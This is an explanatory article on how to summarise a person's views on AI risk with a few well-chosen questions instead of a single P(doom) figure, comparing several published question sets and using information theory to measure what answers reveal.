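# Choosing a few questions that summarise a person's views on AI risk

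## Why one probability says too little about a person's view of AI risk

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe for humanity. The term developed in online forums where people discuss probability and the long-term risks of technology. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and several prominent researchers began to warn about where such systems were heading. It reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, posted that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described the online panic that followed among people who had not known that AI researchers routinely make such estimates.

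People in the field also use the number to summarise their views, but it does this poorly. Two people who both answer "10%" may disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, what it would do and what governments should do now. If one person answers 5% and another 50%, they may have answered different questions. Several writers have therefore suggested asking a few simple questions instead. Dahlgren's *The spectrum of views on AI safety* proposes five.

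### What the number leaves open

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's point that a prediction anyone can check needs an objective measure of the outcome and a deadline. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which Tetlock takes part, includes both. Its AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. An estimate of AI risk should also state its assumptions, because the danger depends on what people do about it. The full form is P(outcome by date | conditions), where the bar means "assuming that". Most publicly stated estimates leave out the outcome, the date or the conditions.

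Hubinger's estimate is unusually complete because it specifies both an outcome (extinction) and a time frame (ten years). But he attached no conditions and, as GDN Online noted, did not say how AI would kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was much less specific at a conference in September 2025, when he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios, in *Amodei on AI* (2025), took this to mean the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's phrase could also cover lesser outcomes, and he gave no date.

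We can't tell from these two numbers whether Amodei is more pessimistic than his colleague Hubinger. Extinction within ten years is one way for things to go really badly, so Hubinger's probability of things going really badly must be at least as high as his probability of extinction by then, and it could easily exceed Amodei's 25%.

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and joined its board in September 2026, has published several probabilities. According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, he gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. Of the 20 percentage points for mass death, 11 came from takeover and 9 from other causes,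 such as more destructive wars. Christiano's ten years start when such AI is built, while Hubinger's period starts today, so comparing their estimates requires knowing when Christiano expects that AI. Two headlines on the same day in 2023 each reported only one estimate, close to one of those he published. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* used that range for a takeover with many or most humans dead, and a British newspaper's headline gave 50% for "doom".

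The outcome people disagree about most is disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether by sudden takeover or by gradual loss of influence. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) discusses four broad approaches to defining existential catastrophe, and human extinction is only one of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines an existential risk as a threat from which humanity could never recover its full potential, which includes permanent disempowerment and an unremovable totalitarian regime as well as extinction. But *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* points out that many people would not call permanent disempowerment "doom", even though it meets the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

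A small forum poll, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, asked readers for the mildest scenario they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 volunteers who answered did not count disempowerment as doom, though so small a sample is weak evidence about anyone else. The pollster's own answers better show how much the definition matters. Assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, here AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks), the pollster gave 15% for mass loss of life and 60% for disempowerment without it. The pollster's P(doom) is therefore 15% if doom means only mass loss of life, and 75% if it also includes disempowerment.

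A different date can change the figure just as much. The science educator Justin Helps told the interviewer Shapira, in *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, that his P(doom) was 70% by 2100 but about 5% by 2040. Asked whether an AI that could kill everyone would do so, he said 95%. These answers are consistent because he was answering different questions.

Assumptions about policy are the hardest to see because speakers seldom mention them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "pretty high" but remained optimistic because he thought humanity would be more likely to rally against the risk as it rose. Anyone who reasons this way can have a low P(doom) and still think the underlying risk is high. By contrast, in a September 2026 statement quoted by Axios, Christiano expects a permanent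 loss of control *if* developers build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment, but he does not say how likely they are to do so.

A made-up example shows how much a single probability can leave out. Suppose three people each give a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and suppose only transformative AI could cause it. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

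- One gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by then and thinks it would end in catastrophe half the time: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- Another gives it an 80% chance of arriving and a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe if it does: 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1.
- The last is certain that it will arrive, and puts 60% on governments regulating it well. The risk is 2% if they do and 22% if they don't: 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.1.

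The last of these people thinks good regulation cuts the risk elevenfold. Nothing in "10%" would tell a listener so.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different complaint. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that these probabilities aren't based on any validated model or method, however carefully people word them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10–20%, calling such estimates wild guesses and gut feeling. If they are right, clearer definitions won't make P(doom) a good measurement of the risk. It could still help to describe a person's views, because people do have these gut feelings, and two people's gut feelings about the same well-defined event are comparable.

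### Five matters a short set might cover

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Amodei has a short timeline. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, by which he means systems that work on their own and have Nobel-level ability in many fields. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected progress towards AGI to take decades. It also cites the economist Tyler Cowen's 2023 guess that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. Someone with that view might answer "never" when asked for the year of transformative AI, so the scale needs to include that answer.

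**Disempowerment.** At the high end, a person believes that AI systems much faster and cleverer than people won't keep taking direction from them. The forum pollster gave this reason for 60%. At the low end, a person expects people to keep directing AI as they direct other machinery, and societies to recover from any disasters. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is presumably close to the low end, since he considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

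A **threat model** is an account of how AI would cause harm. Some people worry that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, or that a small group will use it to seize power. Others worry that AI systems could pursue goals of their own, even if every developer meant well. Grey and Segerie call these misuse and misalignment, and they add systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or a growing dependence on AI, which can arise without anyone intending them. On a scale from misuse to misalignment, someone mainly worried about systemic risks would probably end up in the middle, along with people who fear misuse and misalignment equally and people who fear neither.

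A **slowdown** is a deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, by law, treaty or the developers' own choice. Views range from strong support to strong opposition. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, is near the end that favours a slowdown, as is *A Narrow Path*, a policy proposal that calls for an international oversight system to avert extinction. People at the other end believe that delay does more harm than the technology would. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign against technology and life.

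**Openness** is the question of how far developers should release their most capable models for anyone to run and modify, usually by publishing the trained parameters ("open weights"). Supporters fear that one company or government will end up holding all the powerful AI, and think it is safest to spread it widely. Opponents reply that people who want to build weapons can also use anything a developer publishes. Second Thoughts links the dispute to whether new technology will favour attack or defence, since wide distribution is much safer if defenders have the advantage.

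### Beliefs and preferences

Timelines, disempowerment and threat model are questions about what will happen, which events may eventually settle, while slowdown and openness are questions about what people should do. A probability alone doesn't determine someone's answers to the last two, because people differ widely in how much risk they will accept. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* says that a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. The pollster from the forum would call AGI development unacceptable only at a P(doom) of 80%, partly because most of that doom would be mild disempowerment, under which AI would probably still help with poverty and ageing.

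Second Thoughts takes the opposing view that policy disagreements mostcome from unstated factual assumptions. If so, a few good factual questions would predict a person's policies, and questions about slowdown and openness would be redundant. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the world was on course for AGI by 2027, expects superintelligence to decide military contests. That belief could support slowing down, but he wants the United States and its allies to race ahead and negotiate afterwards. He thinks any agreement to pause would collapse because a lead of a few months would be decisive. This reason is factual, which supports Second Thoughts' thesis, but it concerns international cooperation, which isn't among the three belief axes. A direct question about slowdown would still record his position. When there is room for only a few questions, that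 is a good reason to ask about policy, even if facts drive most of the disagreement.

A person who expects a slowdown will give later timelines and a lower risk when asked what will happen than when asked what would happen if development continued unchecked, so answers to the two kinds of question are not directly comparable. Dahlgren therefore asks respondents to assume no further regulation when they answer the question about disempowerment.

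### Between a party question and a survey

"What's your P(doom)?" takes seconds to ask, but it is vague, mainly because it leaves its terms undefined. Expert surveys define their terms, which makes their questions longer. Dahlgren quotes an item that asks how far the respondent agrees that resolving the core challenges of a research sub-area, and implementing the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. The item defines severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact, and the description of the sub-area can add another thirty words. Each definition serves a purpose, but together they make the item too long to ask in casual conversation.

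Dahlgren wants questions that a person could answer at a cocktail party and that still reveal core beliefs. These goals conflict, because naming an outcome, a date and a policy makes a question more exact but harder to keep in mind, and each extra question tries the respondent's patience. How much detail to include and how many questions to ask depend on how the answers will be used.

### How much error each use can bear

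A short set of questions could open a conversation. Harford wonders whether exchanging P(doom) estimates is a way to start serious discussions about AI or to avoid them, and If Anyone Builds It criticises people for "ghoulishly trading" the numbers at parties. Dahlgren is kinder about the practice, because in her experience people who ask usually just want to hear someone's general take. For this purpose even large errors do little harm, because the speakers can correct them immediately. When Shapira interviewed Helps, he recalled his guest's figure for 2040 as perhaps 10%. Helps thought it was 5% and added that the numbers were loose, and the conversation moved on.

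Comparing groups, such as economists and AI safety researchers, is more demanding. Individual answers can still be rough if their errors are independent, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents. With 100 respondents, it is a tenth of what it is with one. Surveying more people does not reduce errors that a whole group shares. If the economists take "doom" to mean extinction and the safety researchers also include disempowerment, the gap between their average answers will reflect that difference in definition, even with ten thousand respondents in each group.

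Tracking one person over time requires the most precise answers, because errors can't be averaged out across many people. A change is the difference between two answers, each with its own error. If those errors are independent and of equal size, the typical error in the difference is about 1.4 times as large (the square root of two). The gap between Helps's 5% and Shapira's 10% is harmless in conversation, but if one person gave those two answers a year apart, their estimate of the risk would seem to have doubled. An unusual reading of the question does no harm here, as long as the person keeps to it.

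In December 2025 the economist Noah Smith gave a P(doom) of 0.1%, meaning extinction. A few months later his figure was about 10%, which Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, treats as a massive update. But the new figure covered extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and Smith said he might earlier have put collapse at 1%. The rise is tenfold from that estimate and a hundredfold from the figure he gave in December. He had also pressed several AI models, which started at 1.5%, until they raised their estimates to 10%. His opinion of superintelligence had hardly changed, and he still thought it very unlikely to kill everyone. But he now took seriously the possibility of a person telling a capable AI agent to create and release a virus. A question about his threat model would have picked up that change directly.

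## Question sets people have drawn up

Threat model is among the five questions that Dahlgren wishes people would ask her in place of P(doom). Her post carries no date, but she cites an expert survey from 2023, so she wrote it then or later. In paraphrase, she wants people to ask:

- In what year will transformative AI arrive?
- If governments add no further regulation, how likely is it that AI systems will gradually disempower humanity before 2050?
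- Do the main risks come from bad actors, who would use AI to develop destructive technologies and concentrate power, or from AI systems that seek to eliminate humanity?
- How heavily should the government regulate future AI systems?
- Should all leading AI companies have to open-source their models, so that everyone has equal access to the most powerful ones?

This is roughly her order of importance. She thinks the answers translate naturally into numbers from −1 to 1, and she would plot timeline, disempowerment and threat model on three axes so that people could see how far they stand from each other. She compares the plot to a political spectrum and grants that any such plot simplifies.

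She gives no rule for turning answers into numbers, and the choice of rule affects how far apart people appear on the plot. The simplest rule for a probability *p* is 2*p* − 1, which puts 50% at zero. Under this rule, 1% and 10% are 0.18 apart (−0.98 and −0.80), and so are 41% and 50%, although most people would call the first gap a tenfold disagreement and hardly notice the second. A timeline axis also needs a first and a last year. People who answer 2030 and 2040 are 0.2 apart if the axis covers a century, but 1.0 apart, half the length of the axis, if it covers twenty years.

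### Where the five questions conflict

Gradual disempowerment can come from a growing dependence on AI that nobody intends. Someone who thinks this is 70% likely has no good answer to the threat-model question, where the only options are bad actors and AI systems that want to eliminate humanity. Elsewhere in her post, Dahlgren writes of gradual disempowerment "from power-seeking AI", which fits those options slightly better, but an AI system could seek power without wanting anyone dead.

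The word "gradual" is a bigger problem. Suppose a person gives 60% to a sudden AI takeover before 2050 and 5% to a gradual one. They would truthfully answer 5% to the disempowerment question, which becomes −0.9 on the plot. This would place one of the most worried respondents beside people who think AI risk is overblown.

The 2050 deadline causes a milder problem, because a person who expects transformative AI in 2060 will give a near-zero probability of disempowerment by 2050, whatever they think would happen afterwards. The disempowerment axis therefore partly measures the same thing as the timeline axis, and a low score could mean that the person expects AI to be safe or that they expect it to arrive after 2050.

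"Bad actors" also covers both terrorists and a small group seizing power. Fear of terrorists is a reason to restrict access to powerful models, whereas fear of a power grab is a reason to widen it. People with either fear would choose the bad-actor end of the scale, so their score doesn't show whether they favour openness.

The openness question won't reliably separate them either, because it asks whether release should be compulsory. A libertarian who thinks every developer should be free to publish would answer no, and so would a security official who wants to make publication a crime. Offering a choice between requiring, allowing and forbidding release would distinguish these two. The question is also worded in favour of yes, because its phrase about equal access gives a reason for release and it includes no reason against.

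Dahlgren labels this topic centralisation and suggests an alternative question, whether the state should own the leading AI labs. Anyone who swaps the questions must also reverse the scale, because a yes to state ownership favours centralisation and a yes to compulsory open-sourcing favours decentralisation.

She labels the regulation question "views on AI slowdown", but heavy regulation, such as strict rules on privacy and copyright, might barely slow development. Her alternative is to ask what minimum intervention would prevent gradual disempowerment. The answer would show what a person thinks would work, but not what they support, since someone could believe that only a worldwide halt would suffice and still oppose one.

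Even a careful forecaster could answer the timeline question in several ways, although it looks the most straightforward of the five. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In the single scenario he finds most likely, it arrives in 2031. He could therefore truthfully name either 2031 or 2034 as the year, and a listener would not learn from either answer that he puts a 25% chance on AGI not arriving by 2045. Dahlgren recommends asking for the rough shape of a person's probability distribution, but in her timeline question she asks only for a year.

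Her alternative wordings, which replace transformative AI with AGI or with AI capable of automating 99% of fully remote jobs, would shift the answer further. In Alexander's most likely scenario, AI can do most knowledge work in 2031 but doesn't take over more than half of jobs until the late 2030s, and economic output rises sharply around the same time or in the early 2040s. He would therefore give a date in the early 2030s if asked about AI's ability, but one closer to 2040 if asked about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.

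### Putting probabilities on statements

In December 2023 Rob Bensinger posted an "AI views snapshot" on Twitter, a picture listing about a dozen statements for other people to fill in and share. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its warnings about AI takeover. He thought arguments about AI on the site had become arguments about who belonged to which tribe (doomers, accelerationists, effective altruists or techno-optimists), and he hoped that probabilities for concrete claims would work better than labels. A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* similarly worried that sorting people into sides could make the sides more real and leave less room for nuanced views.

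Most of the statements concern "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Some are about whether such AI is physically possible and whether it will exist by 2035 or by 2100. Others are about whether AIs will then be able to disempower humanity within ten years, whether they will do so, and whether the first STEM+ AI will do so within three months. The remaining statements are about whether the future would go as well if AI wiped out humanity and colonised the universe itself, whether people could in principle build vastly superhuman AI that reliably does good, and whether researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem in time. They also cover whether technical research is more useful than policy work, whether governments will handle the risk reasonably, and whether it would be a huge tragedy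 never to build STEM+ AI.

For each statement, respondents mark one of several probability ranges, which run from below 1% to above 99%. They also mark which ranges they think a reasonable and informed person could choose. This second answer shows how much disagreement a respondent will tolerate, which an estimate of risk does not. But its meaning depends on who counts as informed. One respondent thought that fewer than a thousand people on Earth did, and possibly fewer than a hundred.

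The snapshot avoids the problem with the 2050 deadline because its statements about disempowerment begin "if STEM+ AI is built", so someone with a late timeline can still give a high probability. Separating "able" from "will" is also useful. AIs can't disempower humanity without being able to, so dividing the probability for "will" by the probability for "able" gives the probability that they would use the ability if they had it. Someone who answers 80% for "able" and 20% for "will" thinks there is a 25% chance that capable AIs would disempower humanity, while someone who answers 20% to both thinks they certainly would. These two people would give the same answer to a question about disempowerment alone.

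Readers soon found faults. One pointed out that the three-month statement combines a fast takeoff (a very rapid rise in AI ability) with misalignment, so people who expect a fast takeoff with friendly AI must give it a low probability, as must people who expect a slow takeoff with hostile AI. The reader suggested asking about fast takeoff alone, or on the assumption that the AI is misaligned.

The same reader asked whether "disempower" includes a benevolent takeover, in which an aligned AI takes charge of everything and creates a decent utopia. The snapshot doesn't specify this, so someone who thinks such a takeover is likely could answer either 5% or 90%. Before answering, another respondent defined humanity as remaining in power as long as most governments still collect taxes and spend them on things like roads and hospitals, and at least half of the world's energy serves ends that particular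 people want. The respondent noted that under a loftier definition, in which people mainly use their power to improve humanity's long-term prospects, humanity has never been empowered.

The statement about a universe without people has a subtler ambiguity, because people with identical beliefs could give it very different probabilities. A reader imagined that an AI-only future has a 1% chance of being great, that a human future has a 40% chance, and that each is otherwise mediocre. If the two chances are independent, the AI future goes at least as well as the human one whenever it is great or both are mediocre, which has a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6, or about 60%. But someone might instead answer 1%, the chance that the AI future is great.

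The snapshot has no statement about misuse or the concentration of power, so one respondent could raise a worry about them only in written comments. This person's answers were optimistic, putting the chance of AIs disempowering humanity below 1% and the chance of researchers solving enough of the alignment problem above 99%. But the same person worried that companies with perfectly controllable AI would make most people economically worthless and then have no incentive to keep them alive or treat them well.

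### Audrey Tang's answers

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, answered that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but not by 2100. A reader took this to mean 99% for 2035 and 1% for 2100, and asked whether it was a contradiction. It is if "by 2100" has its usual meaning of "at some time before the end of 2100", because anything that exists by 2035 then also counts as existing by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower.

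Tang read the statement as being about the year 2100 and took the definition literally. STEM+ AI has to outdo the best human scientists, so the standard rises whenever they improve. Tang expected AI systems that are good at connecting people to help scientists improve so much that no AI would be ahead of them. Another reader called this view "extremely wild", arguing that people would mostly slow such AIs down by working with them, though a law against building STEM+ AI without human partners might change that.

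Tang's answers were consistent, however unlikely the forecast. The problem is the statement's wording, which leaves unclear whether an AI has to stay ahead and which generation of scientists it has to beat. Anyone who saw only the answer for 2100 would have concluded that Tang thought such AI was impossible or very remote, when Tang expected it within about twelve years. The question could avoid this problem by asking when AI will *first* surpass a fixed standard, such as the best scientists of 2023. Dahlgren's alternative question about AGI needs the same change, since it compares AI with human abilities without specifying which humans.

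The snapshot worked well as a conversation-starter here. A more worried reader quickly identified the largest disagreements with Tang, which were whether researchers would solve alignment in time and whether governments would be reasonable, so the two had something definite to argue about. Tang had seen policymakers become more concerned and, from experience with pandemics, expected them to move quickly once AI had done some specific large-scale harm. The reader agreed that policymakers were becoming more concerned but didn't expect them to act fast enough. This was one friendly exchange between two well-informed people, so it is little evidence of how the snapshot would work with strangers.

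### Shorter and longer sets

A "map" for discussing AI risk, also from an online forum, uses only five scores. They cover how much control people have over the AI's design, how far its goals would differ from ours without such control, how capable it will be and how soon, how hard it would be for it to take over the physical world, and how well people can coordinate against it. Each score runs from 0, dire for humanity, to 100, completely favourable. The author prefers scores to probabilities because many people get stuck on the mathematics, and describes using them to explain the topic to a parent. The parent might reply that 20 seems too low for one of the scores, and they can then discuss that score.

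The author's example scores are 20, 30, 40, 60 and 20, and people may combine them as they like. The average is 34, which sounds gloomy. But the author also suggests that people comfortable with probabilities could estimate the chance of a bad result in each area and multiply those chances. If the example scores were probabilities of a good result, this would give 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 11%. Multiplying is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier areas have gone badly, and if catastrophe requires all five to go badly. The scores are a good way to find a disagreement but a poor basis for calculating a total.

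Alexander wrote a much more detailed list after someone misinterpreted his beliefs. It contains about fourteen main estimates, most with a definition and arguments in both directions. Several concern the "point of no return", after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that something else will permanently limit humanity's potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a bioweapon or nuclear war along the way. Together these make 44% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), although his stated P(doom) is 20%.

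How he accounts for a possible pause also shows how people arrive at such a number. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed all the risk, his 20% would fall to 12%. He leaves it at 20%, partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already going well, and partly because a pause mostly delays the danger. He suspects his real figure is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% once he factors in the chance of one, but he rounds both to 20%. He admits he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

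Alexander's fourteen estimates don't answer all of Dahlgren's questions. He gives a detailed timeline and says he nervously supports activism for a pause, but his numbers don't yield a probability of *gradual* disempowerment before 2050. His only comment on openness is a prediction that the first AI disaster to really frighten people will lead to a ban on open-source AI, which he counts as a reason for optimism about bioweapons. A long set of questions can give a much fuller picture of a person and still lack an answer needed to compare them with someone who answered a different set.

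An "epistemic audit" from 2026 instead tracks how uncertain a person is. Its author had felt increasingly unsure about AI risk and wondered whether the evidence had become more confusing or whether earlier confidence had been misplaced. The audit divides the subject into ten domains, including timelines, alignment, misuse and structural risks. Users rate their uncertainty in each as low, medium or high, and as falling, stable or rising, and they can repeat the exercise every few months. The author's first summary had three lows, five mediums and two highs. Someone sure that alignment will fail and someone sure that it will succeed would both report low uncertainty, so comparing their views requires the separate spreadsheet columns where users write down their beliefs.

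*The Crux List*, by another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, is the longest set here in ordinary prose. Its questions are nested and open, with no answer scale, and Mowshowitz advises readers to pick the sections that interest them. In the table, "axes" means timeline, disempowerment, threat model, slowdown and openness, and the times are rough estimates based on each set's length.

| Set | Length | Answer format | Axes covered | Time needed |
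|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlgren's questions | 5 questions | A year, a probability and three opinions, converted to −1 to 1 | All five, with the faults described above | 5 minutes |
| Bensinger's snapshot | About 12 statements | Ranges of probability | Timeline and disempowerment; policy only indirectly | 10 minutes |
| Five-score map | 5 scores | 0 to 100 | Timeline and disempowerment | 5 minutes |
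| Alexander's opinions | About 14 main estimates | Probabilities and dates, with arguments | Timeline, disempowerment and threat model; slowdown mostly as a forecast | 30 minutes to read, longer to answer |
| Zvi's list | A very long nested list | Open questions | Mainly disempowerment and threat model | Several hours |
| Epistemic audit | 10 domains, each with several questions | Level and direction of uncertainty; beliefs in writing | Timeline, disempowerment and threat model; coordination and remedies | 15 minutes for a summary, hours in full |

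### Whether a few questions can be enough

Zvi doubts that the subject can be reduced to a few questions. He collected cruxes, meaning questions whose answers could change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AGI, and chose those on which he was very uncertain or had met strong disagreement. He found that they did not converge on a small number, and he thinks this reflects the problem itself. In his view, there are many disagreements that influence each other, with no compact one at the centre, and different people care about different ones.

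His questions about shutting down an uncontrolled AGI illustrate the difficulty. He asks when people would notice it, whether governments would cooperate, whether it depends on a few cloud services that someone could switch off, and how long people would tolerate losing the internet. Two people could disagree about all of these and still both put the chance of a successful shutdown at 30%.

But a summary doesn't need to contain every reason behind a view. All of these questions bear on whether people could shut the AGI down, and so on the probability of disempowerment. A person who states that probability has already combined the reasons, however roughly. Each score in the five-score map likewise combines many arguments. A listener who hears only the summary won't know what would change the person's mind. The listener can recover some of this in conversation by asking "why?", but a researcher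 with a thousand completed forms can't.

This reply doesn't cover everything on Zvi's list. He begins by asking what would count as a catastrophe, and whether a permanent dictatorship would, or human extinction that was voluntary, slow and pleasant. People strongly disagreed about most of the 20 concrete scenarios in a Twitter thread he cites. These disagreements change which event a probability is about, so they aren't reasons behind the probability. He would rather have people compare the value of different futures than sort them into catastrophes and non-catastrophes. That is far too much to ask at a party, but a short question can at least name one outcome and leave its value for another question.

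His claim that different people emphasise different things is also harder to answer by reasoning alone. A short set of questions works only if a listener can use the answers to guess many of the person's other views. If someone's timeline and threat model were unrelated to their other opinions, five questions would yield only five isolated facts, however well they were worded. Only data from many respondents can show whether beliefs about AI risk are correlated strongly enough for a short set to work.

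## Theory: how much a few answers can tell

Information theory can measure how closely beliefs must go together for a few questions to summarise them. Shannon (1948) developed it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* to work out how fast a telegraph or telephone line can carry messages. He set aside what a message means and treated it as one choice from a set of possible messages. An answer to a survey question is also a choice from a set, so the same mathematics applies.

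### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a listener is before hearing an answer. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where log₂ of a number is the power of 2 that equals it, so log₂ 8 is 3 and log₂ ¼ is −2.

DeDeo, in *Information Theory*, explains the formula through the game of twenty questions. Suppose someone is thinking of a car with probability 50%, a bird with 25% or a tree with 25%. The best plan is to ask "Is it a car?" and, if it isn't, "Is it a bird?" Half the time this takes one question and half the time two, so the average is 1.5. The formula also gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. In general, the entropy is equal to or slightly below the average number of questions under the best plan.

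Entropy is zero when the listener already knows the answer. For a given number of possibilities, it is highest when they are all equally likely. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify the right one.

Mutual information is the amount by which an answer reduces the listener's uncertainty about something else:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

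Here X is what the listener wants to know, Y is the answer, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after hearing Y, averaged over the possible answers. The average reduction in uncertainty, H(X) − H(X | Y), is zero if X and Y are unrelated. It is never negative, although a particular answer can leave the listener less certain about X than before.

A question can have high entropy and still be useless. "What's your star sign?" has twelve roughly equally common answers, so its entropy is about 3.6 bits, but presumably almost none of that is information about a person's views on AI.

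### Four types of person

Suppose people differ in only two beliefs. The first is the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2050, which people with short timelines put at 90% and people with long timelines put at 10%. The second is the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it arrived by then, which some people put at 90% and others at 10%. If nothing else could cause the catastrophe, a person's P(doom) for 2050 is the product of the two probabilities.

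| Type | Transformative AI by 2050 | Catastrophe if it arrives | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, high risk | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Short timeline, low risk | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Long timeline, high risk | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Long timeline, low risk | 10% | 10% | 1% |

If the four types are equally common, a listener starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which type a person is. The listener asks, "Is your P(doom) above 10%?" Only people who expect a short timeline and a high risk say yes, and for them no uncertainty remains. The other three-quarters say no, which leaves three equally likely types, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. On average, 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits remain, so the question yields 0.81 bits.

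Asking whether transformative AI will probably arrive by 2050 splits the four types evenly and gives 1 bit. Asking whether it would probably cause a catastrophe if it did arrive gives another bit, so the two answers together identify each person's type. Asking the P(doom) question and then the timeline question gives only 1.5 bits in total, because people with a long timeline answer no to both, whatever they think of the risk.

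Asking for P(doom) as a number is better than asking whether it is above 10%. The answers are then 81%, 9% and 1%, which yield 1.5 bits. Half a bit is missing because half the population answers 9%, and these people are evenly divided between opposite views.

Real beliefs are probably more closely related than this. Suppose that 40% of people expect a short timeline and a high risk, 40% expect a long timeline and a low risk, and the two mixed types make up 10% each. The listener's initial uncertainty is then 1.72 bits. The timeline question still yields 1 bit, but the risk question adds only 0.72 bits, because a person's view of the risk can now be predicted from their timeline four times out of five. The other 0.28 bits in the risk answer are information it shares with the timeline answer.

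P(doom) summarises this population much better. The yes-or-no version gives 0.97 of the 1.72 bits, and the number gives 1.52, because only a fifth of people now give the ambiguous answer of 9%. So the case against P(doom) depends partly on how common the mixed views are.

Shannon called this predictability redundancy, and defined it as the share of the maximum entropy that patterns remove. It is about 14% in the 40–10–10–40 population, and he estimated it at roughly 50% for ordinary English. One of his methods was to delete some letters from a text and see whether a person could restore them. A short set of questions relies on the same ability, because the listener has to infer the answers to the questions that were left out.

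### When people misread the question

These figures assume that everyone understands the question and answers it correctly. If misreading flips a fifth of the answers to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, it yields only 0.28 bits, even though 80% of the answers are still right. The listener doesn't know which answers are wrong, so each answer leaves 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, the same amount as in an 80–20 bet.

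Shannon gave a similar example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The line loses 81 bits of information a second rather than 10, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If noise made the output unrelated to the input, half the digits would still be right by chance, but the receiver could do equally well by flipping a coin.

The 0.28 bits here equal the information the two beliefs share in the 40–10–10–40 population, because the listener guesses right 80% of the time in both cases. In that population, a listener would learn no more about a person's view of the risk from a direct question that a fifth of people misread than from the person's timeline. Careful wording can therefore add as much information as an extra question.

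Misreading also means that an unpredictable answer may be uninformative, because the person may be guessing. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) deals with this problem in robots that learn what people want by asking them questions. A robot that chooses questions only because their answers are unpredictable can end up asking ones that people find hard to answer. Choosing questions by mutual information avoids this, because mutual information equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's real preferences were known. This favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

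### Composite and conditional questions

P(doom) is the product of two probabilities, that transformative AI arrives by 2050 and that it leads to doom if it does, so people can agree on it for opposite reasons. The two mixed types both arrive at 9%, one from 0.9 × 0.1 and the other from 0.1 × 0.9. If both became certain that transformative AI would arrive by 2050, P(doom) would rise to 10% for the person with the short timeline and to 90% for the person with the long timeline.

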